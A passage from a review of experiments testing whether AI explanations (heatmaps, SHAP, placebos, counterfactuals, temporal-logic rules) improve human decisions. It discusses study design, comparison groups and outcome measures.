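Lai and Tan also included a placebo, a heatmap that shaded ten random words. In the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, accuracy was higher than with the prediction alone by 0.10 with the real heatmap (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), 0.08 with the similar reviews (0.04 to 0.11) and 0.07 with the random heatmap (0.03 to 0.10). Random shading contains no information about how the model works, so most of the benefit from the real heatmap may have had nothing to do with its content.

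The benefit most likely came from people following the model more often, on 78.7% of reviews with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. Someone who followed an 87% accurate model on 78.7% of reviews, with no idea which predictions were right, would be correct on 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2% of reviews. The workers scored 72.5%, so they gained only about one point by telling right predictions from wrong ones. The same calculation gives 67.3% for the random heatmap, and those workers scored about 69%. People who read one sentence about the model's accuracy, with no explanation, did slightly better than either group.

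The real heatmap was still more persuasive than the random one, and Lai and Tan conclude that people learned something from the words it shaded. They also tested heatmaps without predictions. People who saw these were slightly more accurate than people who saw only the review, and the difference was statistically significant. Lai and Tan suspect that this gain came from the practice examples. One participant had noticed that the words "my" and "I" were common in a fake example and looked for them in later reviews. As with the clue about "Chicago", the participant had learned about fake reviews rather than the model.

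### Beer and book reviews

The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, included two tasks besides the beer reviews described earlier: judging 50 book reviews, and answering 20 logic questions of the kind used for admission to American law schools. Altogether, 1,626 people took part. The researchers again chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people were. On the logic questions, for example, the model scored 65% and people scored 67% in a pilot.

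The researchers tested highlights for the model's predicted answer and highlights for both possible answers. An adaptive version added highlights for the other answer only when the model's confidence was low. Participants in a pilot had complained about the quality of the explanations, so one of the researchers chose phrases by hand for another version. The logic questions used short written arguments instead of highlights.

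On all three tasks, people who saw only the prediction and the confidence did better than either people or the model alone. No explanation added significantly to this, even when a person had written it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the two review tasks and estimated these changes in accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Explanation | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted answer | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
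| Both answers | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| Adaptive | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| Adaptive, with phrases chosen by hand | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

Some of these averages combine effects in opposite directions. On beer reviews and logic questions, highlights or arguments for the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, they made people about 5% more accurate when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot. After catching a few, participants may have relied on the model less, however convincing its explanations were.

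Guo and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to how well people could already do without explanations. On fake reviews, the decisions people made without explanations contained only about a fifth of the information that an ideal agent could get from the text. Given the heatmap or the similar reviews in addition to those decisions, the agent recovered between 26% and 39% of the missing information. On beer and book reviews, the explanations gave the agent almost no information beyond what people's decisions already contained, except for the highlights for the predicted answer on book reviews. They say that researchers who had first collected decisions without explanations would have known not to expect much from the beer and book review experiment.

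That is plausible, but Guo and colleagues knew both results when they did the analysis, and the experiments differed in other ways. The model was 36 points more accurate than unaided people on fake reviews, so anything that made people follow it was bound to help, but it was only two points more accurate on beer reviews. Lai and Tan's comparison group saw only the model's prediction, while Bansal and colleagues' also saw its confidence.

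The random heatmap is the hardest result for this account to explain. If explanations help by supplying information that people's decisions lack, random shading should not have raised accuracy by 0.07. A large human-complementary value means people have a lot to gain, but they may gain it by deferring to the model without getting better at judging the cases.

The ceilings are also approximate. The ideal agent was given only the group of similar reviews a text belonged to, while participants read the text itself. Guo and colleagues warn that people who see more than the agent does could in principle beat it.

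### Auditing a model with features from inside it

In a third demonstration, a judge had to decide whether a language model's training data had included toxic comments. Guo and colleagues trained one model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. For each case, the judge saw a piece of text, one model's continuation of it, and descriptions of up to five features that were active inside that model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, each meant to correspond to something a person can recognize.

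A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human judge and also wrote the descriptions of the features. Its accuracy did not change when it saw one or two features, and rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. An ideal agent could have got nearly all the useful information from the first three. Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge left much of this information unused and suggest that training might help. No people took part, so the experiment did not measure how much the features would help a human auditor.

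The proof that explanations add nothing for an ideal agent does not seem to apply to this task. It assumes that anyone with the input and the output could work out the explanation. Here the judge must identify which of two models wrote the text, and the active features may differ between the models even when the text is the same. An ideal agent could therefore learn something from the features that it could not learn from the text, and a person could benefit from them even if they had missed nothing in the text.

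### The wider record

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that discussed the experiment on bird images and hotel reviews. It combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues cite it as covering 370 studies, but many experiments contributed several effect sizes.

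Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by how much individual scores vary. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

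Showing people an explanation made no significant difference, and neither did showing them the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both and more to the kind of task and how people divide it with the AI.

Their result is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. They compared a person working with AI to the better of the two alone, which doesn't measure the behavioural value of an explanation. They also compared explanations across experiments with different tasks, models and participants. The results varied enormously, and 97.7% of that variation was beyond what chance within experiments would produce, so the review could easily miss a modest benefit from explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues note that about 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, so the review gives less evidence about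 writing or design.

Medical studies show a similar pattern for AI help in general. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 health care studies and found that AI usually improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the case passed from one to the other.

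More recently, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations directly with no explanation. It tested Shapley values, a common way of dividing a model's prediction among the features of a case. Suppose a fraud model gives a typical payment a risk of 10%. A large amount alone raises the risk to 30%, a new card alone raises it to 20%, and both together raise it to 60%. The amount adds 20 points if counted first and 40 if counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30 points. The new card adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20, and the two values add up to the whole rise of 50 points.

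A program that calculates these values has to replace the features it leaves out. It can use zeros, averages or values from other cases, and each choice can give a different explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions with a control in which people had no explanation. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total. Some were real card payments, and others came from public data on loans, incomes and risks in pregnancy.

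None of the eight versions reliably changed people's accuracy. Compared with no explanation, they multiplied the odds of a correct decision by between 0.76 and 1.19. But the estimates are imprecise. For one version, the factor was 1.04 with a standard error of 0.20, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. If people were right on 80% of cases without an explanation, that range would put their accuracy with one between about 74% and 86%. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from that version, but not a benefit of a few percentage points.

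People did become more confident. All eight estimates were in that direction, and for three versions the odds of reporting higher confidence rose by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output too readily. The concern is reasonable, but people who feel surer of a decision have not necessarily followed the model more often. Few of the participants were professionals, but many knew a lot about machine learning, and 25 of the 37 had experience with Shapley values. Unfamiliarity is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of benefit.

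### When explanations have helped

In the eight earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, people did better when they saw a model's predictions with explanations. On one task about nutrition, people alone were right 46% of the time, people with the model 74%, and the model alone 75%. On another, about incomes, the figures were 65%, 73% and 75%. Copying the model could have produced nearly all of these gains, and people largely seem to have done that with the fake hotel reviews. Gains from copying disappear when the model is no better than the person.

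Explanations might help more if they told people where a model tends to fail. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance on a control task. Guo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this, which is that a general statement about how reliable a model is can help people use what they know themselves. They disagree with researchers who hold that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the prediction in front of them. A physician who learns that a model often misreads radiographs of older patients can't use this to verify any particular prediction, but has a reason to give more weight to their own examination when the patient is old.

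Feedback may also matter. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and recorded whether participants learned the right answer after each case. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback.

When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, but the interval included zero (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

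This fits the theory, since the ideal agent knows how often each signal goes with each state, while people have to learn it from experience. Someone who never finds out whether the model was right has little chance to learn which explanations accompany its mistakes. But the positive estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes, and studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways that affected the results. In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to agree with a more accurate AI when they had informative signals to learn from.

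Good results from people who get both explanations and feedback don't show that the explanations helped. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned after every case whether they had been right, and person and model together did better than either alone on every task. But they did just as well without the explanations, when participants saw only the model's prediction and confidence. None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment. To find out whether feedback makes explanations more useful, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get the explanation, the feedback, both or neither.

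## Choosing the task and the participants

Most of the experiments described so far asked online workers to judge reviews or apartments. Few asked professionals to do their own jobs, mainly because that is slow and expensive. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe how their group at Carnegie Mellon University first tested explanations on professional fraud analysts, who had to take time from their regular work. For its next project, on choosing reviewers for scientific papers, the group therefore started with a simplified task and laypeople.

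At a conference, a meta-reviewer picks researchers who know enough to judge each submitted paper. A program helps by scoring how closely each candidate's publications resemble the paper. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether highlighting passages in those publications would help meta-reviewers choose better. But meta-reviewers are hard to recruit, the experiment would have had to fit into a conference's software, and feedback on each assignment is slow to arrive. So the team gave 271 online workers a similar task. Each worker read a short summary of a news story and picked which of three articles it summarized, with the help of a program's score for each article.

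The risk is that an explanation that helps on the simplified task may not help on the real one, or the other way round.

### The same explanations on two tasks

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same explanations on a proxy task and on a decision about whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a photographed plate of food. A simulated AI, which was correct on three quarters of the plates, explained its answers either by showing four plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. Each participant saw one kind of explanation for 12 plates and the other kind for another 12.

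In the proxy task, 183 people saw the real fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would answer. In the decision task, 65 people saw the AI's answer and the explanation, and judged the food themselves.

| Measure | Predicting the AI, similar plates | Predicting the AI, ingredients | Judging the food, similar plates | Judging the food, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
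| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers gave it higher trust ratings when it showed similar plates. People who judged the food gave the AI higher trust ratings when it listed ingredients, even though they caught fewer of its mistakes that way. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

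The researchers think effort explains the difference. People can't easily predict an AI's answer without studying its explanations, and in that task they preferred the explanation that took less thought. People judging food can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. The researchers suspect many did this with the ingredient lists, which took more effort to check.

They also watched 11 people do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight of the 11 preferred the similar plates, like the people in the proxy task. Talking may have changed their behaviour by making them study explanations they would otherwise have skipped. With so few participants, most of them graduate students, the result could also be due to chance or to who took part.

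The proxy task's ratings favored the similar plates, which were also better for catching mistakes, so the experiments do not show that proxy tasks always mislead. The proxy task's accuracy scores showed no difference between the two explanations. Overall accuracy on the decision task didn't differ significantly either, and a difference appeared only on the plates that the AI got wrong.

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection to checking proxy tasks in this way in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Researchers seldom have access to the real decision, so the task they use as the standard is usually a proxy too. For example, online workers paid to judge photographs of food are not planning their own meals. Ross and colleagues add that doing well on a decision has no clear connection to understanding. This matters to researchers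 who want to measure understanding. But researchers who want to know whether people will use an explanation need a task that leaves people free to ignore it, which the proxy task did not.

### What a task needs

Researchers can't score decisions without knowing which ones were right. For a biopsy, they can look up the later diagnosis. It is much harder to say who would have been the best reviewer for a paper. Matching news summaries to articles is a convenient substitute, because somebody wrote each summary for one particular article. But Kim and colleagues found that their collection often had several articles about the same event, and a summary could fit all of them. They edited these summaries by hand to add a detail that appeared only in the right article. For a story about a volcano in Chile, the detail was that rivers had risen and forced thousands of people to leave.

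A task also needs to leave people room to improve. The ceilings that Guo and colleagues calculate are one way to estimate that room. Kim and colleagues more simply sorted their questions by difficulty. Each participant answered four easy questions, in which the three articles were about different topics, and twelve hard ones, in which the articles shared a topic and differed in small details. On the easy questions, the highest-scoring article was always the right one, and highlighting made no significant difference. On the hard questions, the highest-scoring article was right only a third of the time, no better than picking at random.

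| What people saw besides the articles and scores | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.6% |
| SHAP: words that raised or lowered the score | 35.2% |
| Three key sentences chosen by a summarizing program | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to each sentence of the summary | 58.6% |

People must also need the explanation to do the task well. The SHAP highlights explained a score that was almost useless on the hard questions, so there was little reason to expect them to help. In the volcano story, the SHAP highlights did not clearly mark the sentence about the rivers. The highlights based on similar sentences did mark it, and people who had them answered faster, averaging 33 seconds instead of 42.

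However, the researchers had made the right answer depend on one added detail and had designed these highlights to find such details. A good reviewer for a paper may never have written a sentence that resembles anything in it, so the gain of 12 percentage points might shrink or disappear with real meta-reviewers. Chen and Talwalkar warn that researchers must carefully consider whether results from such a task will carry over, and planned to test the method in more realistic settings.

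One way to check whether people need an explanation is to work out how well they could do without reading it. In the proxy task with the plates of food, participants saw the real fat content, so they knew the right answer, and the AI gave it about three quarters of the time. Someone who ignored every explanation and always predicted the right answer would have scored about 75%, while the participants averaged 64%. A person could therefore have beaten the average without thinking through the explanations, although Buçinca and colleagues suggest that nobody could do the task that way.

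Researchers can't establish whether an explanation improved people's decisions just by asking them if it helped. In the study of news summaries, most people in every group shown highlights said the highlights helped, even though the group shown SHAP highlights did worse than the group shown none.

### Planting a flaw for people to find

When the task is to find a model's flaws, researchers may not know the right answer in advance. They can get around this by planting a flaw. For *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) wrote a program called Two4Two, which draws two kinds of abstract animal out of blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved in towards its middle, and a "Stretchy" has them moved outwards. In some images, the legs are placed so that nobody could tell which animal it is.

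The researchers built two biases into the images. Among the ambiguous animals, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a model could improve its guesses by using colour. Among the unambiguous animals, Stretchies tended to have rounder blocks and Peekies squarer ones. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to its type.

A model trained on such images may not use the biases. To test whether it did, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute of an image at a time and compared the model's predictions. Moving the legs reversed the prediction in 41.7% of cases, changing the colour in 7.1%, the shape of the blocks in 3.9% and the background in 2.6%. The last two figures are close, but changing the shape tended to shift the prediction in a consistent direction, while changing the background shifted it at random. The right answer was therefore that legs,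 colour and shape were relevant to the model's predictions, and background and posture were not.

Participants had to say whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the model. Earlier researchers had asked people whether a model was fit for use. When Sixt and colleagues tried this in pilot studies, people approved models they knew were biased, so their answers didn't show whether they had noticed the bias.

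The comparison condition was a grid of 50 images, sorted by the animal the model predicted and its confidence. Before testing any explanation against it, the researchers showed the grid to 50 people to see whether it left room for improvement. Of the 43 whose answers they kept, 86% recognized that the legs mattered but only 49% that colour did. They then recruited 240 people for the main study and kept 192.

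| What people saw | Correct on all attributes | Correct on colour | Correct on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of images sorted by prediction | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals: images altered step by step to change the prediction | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts: highlighted regions that the model treats as similar | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

People who guessed at random would have scored 50%. The counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall, but they helped people find the colour bias. They also led some people to think the background mattered, because the method that altered the images had changed it very slightly and a few participants noticed. The concepts did badly partly because a highlighted region often covered the whole animal, so people couldn't tell whether it was the animal's colour, shape or legs that mattered.

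Nobody has prior opinions about Peekies, so participants could learn all they needed from short videos, as with the aliens in the experiment by Lage and colleagues. But the researchers listed the five attributes, which made the task easier in one way than inspecting a real model, where people must first work out which attributes to check. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these images will probably also fail on photographs in which features overlap. Even a method that succeeds may fail on photographs, because they can contain flaws that the researchers did not think to include in their images.

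Artificial tasks are not especially cheap either. Sixt and colleagues ran more than ten pilot studies and spent about £5,000 in total. They estimate that repeating the two final studies would cost about £2,500.

### Trying the task on models of known difficulty

Another way to get a known answer is to try the task on models that people are sure to find easy or hard to understand. Ross and colleagues did this for generative models, programs that turn a few numbers into an image. A person can explore such a model with sliders, one for each number. In one model, which the researchers built to be understandable, the sliders controlled the shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position of a figure. The other was an autoencoder, a model that learns its own numbers from the data, and most of its sliders changed several of these properties at once. Any sensible test of understanding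 should find that people understand the first model better.

In the test Ross and colleagues proposed, people move the sliders until one image matches another. Online workers solved 75% of these problems with the understandable model and 15% with the autoencoder. On a second data set, of wavy lines, they solved 83% and 34%. A third model fell between the two on both data sets, as the researchers expected.

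The researchers compared this with a test more like the usual ones. People saw an image and guessed whether one hidden slider was set to low, medium or high, with sample images for each setting. On the figures, they were right 75% of the time with the understandable model and 61% with the autoencoder. On the wavy lines, they were right 65% of the time with the understandable model and 81% with the autoencoder. Neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons, but someone using only this test on the wavy lines could have concluded that the autoencoder was easier to understand.

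Interviews showed that people were matching pictures without thinking about what the slider did, which one of them called "blind trust" in visual matching. Some questions were also hard for reasons unrelated to understanding. Rotation is an easy idea to grasp, but a figure looks almost the same at the start and end of a full turn, so people could not tell a low rotation setting from a high one.

This check can expose a bad test before anyone relies on it, but it shows only that the test can separate extreme cases. The two models a researcher wants to compare will usually be more alike. Results also depend on whose answers researchers count. In a later experiment with handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues excluded workers who solved no problems. This left 88% of the workers for one model but only 42% for the hardest, so the results probably understate how hard that model was.

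### Checking a robot's rules

The experiment in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) meets most of these requirements. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what a system does over time. For example, "G[470,491](z < 1.69)" means that the quantity z stays below 1.69 at every moment from time 470 to time 491. Replacing G with F would require z to be below 1.69 for at least one moment in that period. Researchers in formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check systems, often say that such rules are interpretable because every symbol has an exact meaning.

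Siu and colleagues looked for evidence of this in papers published between 2012 and 2022. They found 25 that claimed that rules in temporal logic were interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. Three cited social science research in support, but none of them had used it to design its method.

The experiment used a game in which robots play capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a set of rules that the blue team's plans had to obey. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would make the blue team win. They could call the rules valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy them, or invalid because some permitted plan would let blue lose. After practice questions with feedback, each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer,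 and the best performer earned another $25.

Each case has one right answer, which follows from the rules of the game. No program suggests an answer, so people can't do well by copying one. They have to read the rules to know what the robots may do. Researchers recommend such rules for checking that a robot will behave safely before anyone runs it, and the task resembles that job.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged 33%, but always answering "valid" would have averaged 50%, because half of the 60 cases were valid. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were right more than half the time when the rules were valid, but less than half the time when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped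 when they found it. In a safety check, wrongly answering "valid" is the more dangerous mistake, because it lets through rules that permit a failure.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols were not the only difficulty.

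People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, although the correlation was weak (0.28). Siu and colleagues had emailed formal methods research groups to find experts, yet only 13 of the 62 participants counted as familiar with the field. These 13 were highly confident, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other 49 were slightly less confident when they were wrong. This is evidence that experts can be very sure of wrong answers, but only weak evidence that they judge their own answers worse than other people do, because such a small difference in confidence would be hard to detect among 13 people.

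Siu and colleagues point out that formal methods researchers seldom check rules by hand, so even the 13 may have had little practice at this task. Earlier experiments had tested only people with training. In one, by Greenman and colleagues, students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether a single sequence of events obeyed a rule. They were right more often than the participants in the capture-the-flag study, but they had two possible answers instead of three, and checking one sequence is easier than considering every possible plan. Since both the task and the participants were different, it is unclear how much of the gap was due to training.

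The experiment also had no group that checked the robots another way, such as by watching example games. People did badly with these rules, but they might have done just as badly with any other method.

### Students, hobbyists and professionals

The formal methods papers are typical of explainability research. Suh and colleagues could confirm a study with people for fewer than 1% of explainability papers. Many of the studies they found used college students, who are unsuitable if the explanation is meant for doctors or pilots. Several had only two or three experts. Two or three radiologists can tell a researcher that a display is confusing, but they are too few to show whether it improves diagnosis. Of the 128 papers with a study, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many did not mention the participants' expertise or whether the participants knew the researchers. Many researchers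 only asked people whether the system was explainable, or compared their explanation with an obviously worse one.

Experts are easier to find if they enjoy the task. *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019) used Quizbowl, a trivia game that thousands of students play. Players see a question one word at a time, with the hardest clues first, and can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five. The researchers recruited 40 enthusiasts through an online forum and 40 novices from a site for paid online work, and gave each a computer program as a teammate.

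The program could show its top ten guesses with scores, passages of text that supported its first guess, and highlights on the important words of the question. The researchers switched each of these on or off at random for every question, so they could compare how the same person played with and without each one. They analysed 30 players from each group, after leaving out people who had answered very few questions.

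Highlights improved accuracy most for experts, and passages most for novices. Only the experts gained more from seeing both together. Without help, novices waited much longer than experts before answering, but with help they answered at about the same point, although they were right less often. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the novices trusted the program too much. But experts weren't always better judges of it. On one question, three experts rejected its correct guess, Copernicus, even though it showed them a passage that supported it.

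The groups differed in more than expertise. The experts played against each other, while the novices played alone because the researchers thought the game was demanding enough for them. An expert who stops to read a passage may lose the question to an opponent. This could explain why experts did better with highlights, which appear in the question itself. The experts also answered 66 questions each on average, compared with 20 for the novices, so they had more time to learn when the program was reliable. To measure the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give both groups the same game and the same amount of practice.

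### What lay results say about experts

Results from laypeople are most likely to carry over to experts when the results depend on something experts would also face. If highlights leave out the sentence that decides the answer, a meta-reviewer can't use them to find it either. If a counterfactual image changes the background by accident, it could mislead a radiologist in the same way it misleads an online worker. Testing laypeople first can also reveal a shortcut in the test, such as matching pictures in the slider experiment, before experts spend time on it.

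Lay results are less useful for predicting how experts will weigh an explanation against what they already know. A layperson who sees a heatmap on a radiograph cannot tell whether the model used the right part of the lung, but a radiologist may see at once that it was responding to a pacemaker. An explanation that does not help laypeople could therefore help radiologists. One that helps laypeople by persuading them to follow the model could fail to help radiologists, or make their decisions worse if they are already more accurate than the model.

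Kim and colleagues recommend their news task as a first test, to pick out promising methods before anyone tries them in a real application. This saves experts' time, but it can also discard explanations that only experts can use. In the Quizbowl study, showing highlights and passages together gave experts an extra benefit but gave novices none. A researcher who had tested novices first might never have offered the combination to experts.

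## Comparison groups, outcome measures and sample size

Researchers who have a task and participants must still decide what to compare the explanation with, what to measure and how many people to test. A mistake in any of these can make a useless explanation look useful, or hide the benefit of a good one.

### Placebo explanations

Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction by comparing decisions made with both to decisions made with the prediction alone. To test whether the explanation's content matters, they also need a placebo explanation, which looks like the real one but contains no information about how the model reached its prediction.

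Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews had all the necessary groups. The first difference in the table comes from their accuracy figures, and the others come from the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction against no help | The prediction | 11 points |
| Random heatmap against prediction only | The presence of a heatmap | 7 points |
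| Real heatmap against random heatmap | The content of the heatmap | 3 points |
| Real heatmap against prediction only | Presence and content together | 10 points |

A placebo can also be text. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught people chess tactics with a program that recommended moves. Placebo explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", added no information because the program had already recommended the move. The real explanations described the tactic, for example that a pawn was attacking the king and a rook at once.

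Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used a placebo to test whether written explanations of energy forecasts affected readers through their content or only by adding text. The readers were two language models rather than people. The explanations raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy, and the placebo showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text.

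The placebo group should also expect as much from the system as the group that gets real explanations. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes experiments that tested whether people's performance would change if they merely believed that an AI system was adapting the task to them. If such beliefs affect performance, both groups need to be told the same things about the system.

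The screen should also behave the same way for everyone. In the chess experiment, most of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, so people without explanations could move sooner, and their scores depended partly on speed. The placebo group had the same interruptions as the group with real explanations, which made comparing those two groups fairer.

Researchers still need the prediction-only group, because a placebo may do harm. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people chose the best age for members of made-up households to claim Social Security, the American state pension. They practised on ten households. After each one, they saw the right answer, either alone or with a real or placebo explanation. They then judged ten new households without help.

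People who had practised with real explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group (p = .0025), but the difference from the group with no explanations was not significant (p = .073). The placebo group did slightly worse than the group with no explanations, although this could be due to chance. A researcher who had only the placebo group for comparison would have reported a clear benefit, without knowing that part of it might exist only because the placebo increased people's errors.

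### When explanations did worse than a placebo

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an experiment with 796 online workers that used a placebo as the control. Each worker saw ten pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings, and had to say which model in each pair would be more accurate on new listings. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. They tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

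For each pair, workers saw both models' predictions for one listing and the error in each. They also saw bar charts of the features that mattered most to each model. Some charts showed the weights of a linear model fitted by ridge or lasso regression. Others showed SHAP scores for a more complex model, and the placebo charts showed random weights. Dinu and colleagues tested each of these four kinds of chart with 19 features and again with eight more, using eight groups of about 100 people.

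| Chart | Correct with 19 features | Correct with 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 features, people who saw the real ridge weights scored 13.5 points lower than people who saw meaningless ones, and those who saw the lasso weights scored about six points lower. The lasso group still scored slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, so a researcher who compared it only with guessing would have thought the chart helped a little.

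A score of 60% with a placebo is odd. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people with random charts picked the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned that this model would not always be the better one. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten pairs with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, almost exactly matching the placebo groups' scores. The real weights may have made people less accurate by drawing them away from a rule that happened to work on these pairs.

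People with SHAP charts may have done better because the two models behind their charts were easier to tell apart. With 27 features, those models scored 0.65 and 0.29 on the researchers' measure of accuracy, while the two ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46. With 19 features, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so the "right" answer was barely better than the wrong one. The experiment also had no group without a chart, so it cannot show whether random weights helped or hurt compared with no chart.

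### Outcome measures

Even when researchers measure accuracy, the result can depend on how they score it. In the Social Security experiment, participants earned a bonus that fell by a quarter for each year of error, so answers four and eight years off both earned nothing. Shymanski and colleagues found that the group with real explanations did significantly better than the group with none when they compared bonuses (p = .036), but not when they compared years of error (p = .073). They reported both results, but a researcher who chose the measure after seeing the data could have reported only the one they preferred.

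Response time is useful when nearly everyone gets the right answer, because accuracy then cannot show which explanation is easier to use. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018), which predates the paper on aliens, timed people as they worked out what a decision tree would predict. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case that leads to an answer, and predicting that answer is a form of forward simulation. Time means little without accuracy, however, because a quick answer may be careless.

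Combining accuracy and speed in one score can hide which of them changed. In the chess experiment, the score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), and each puzzle took two correct moves. Someone who found them in 50 seconds scored 0.1, and so did someone who needed four moves but took only 25 seconds, though a teacher might not think they had learned equally well.

Confidence helps people only if it is higher when they are right. Satisfaction is an even weaker guide to whether an explanation helps, because in both the chess and the Social Security experiments, people were about as satisfied with placebo explanations as with real ones.

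Reliance is most informative when researchers report it separately for right and wrong predictions, because someone who accepts every prediction does well whenever the model is right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) did this for four ways of explaining how a model identifies birds in photographs. GradCAM and BagNet highlight the parts of the photograph that count towards the answer. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to parts of training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges the matches as a decision tree.

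In one task, online workers saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether it was right. In another, they saw four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one. The researchers hid the names of the species so that people could not rely on what they knew about birds. Fifty people took part in each study.

| Measure | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
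|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right predictions | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted wrong predictions | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Gap between the two | 5.2 points | 18.0 points | 19.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Picked the correct answer from four, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct answer from four, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

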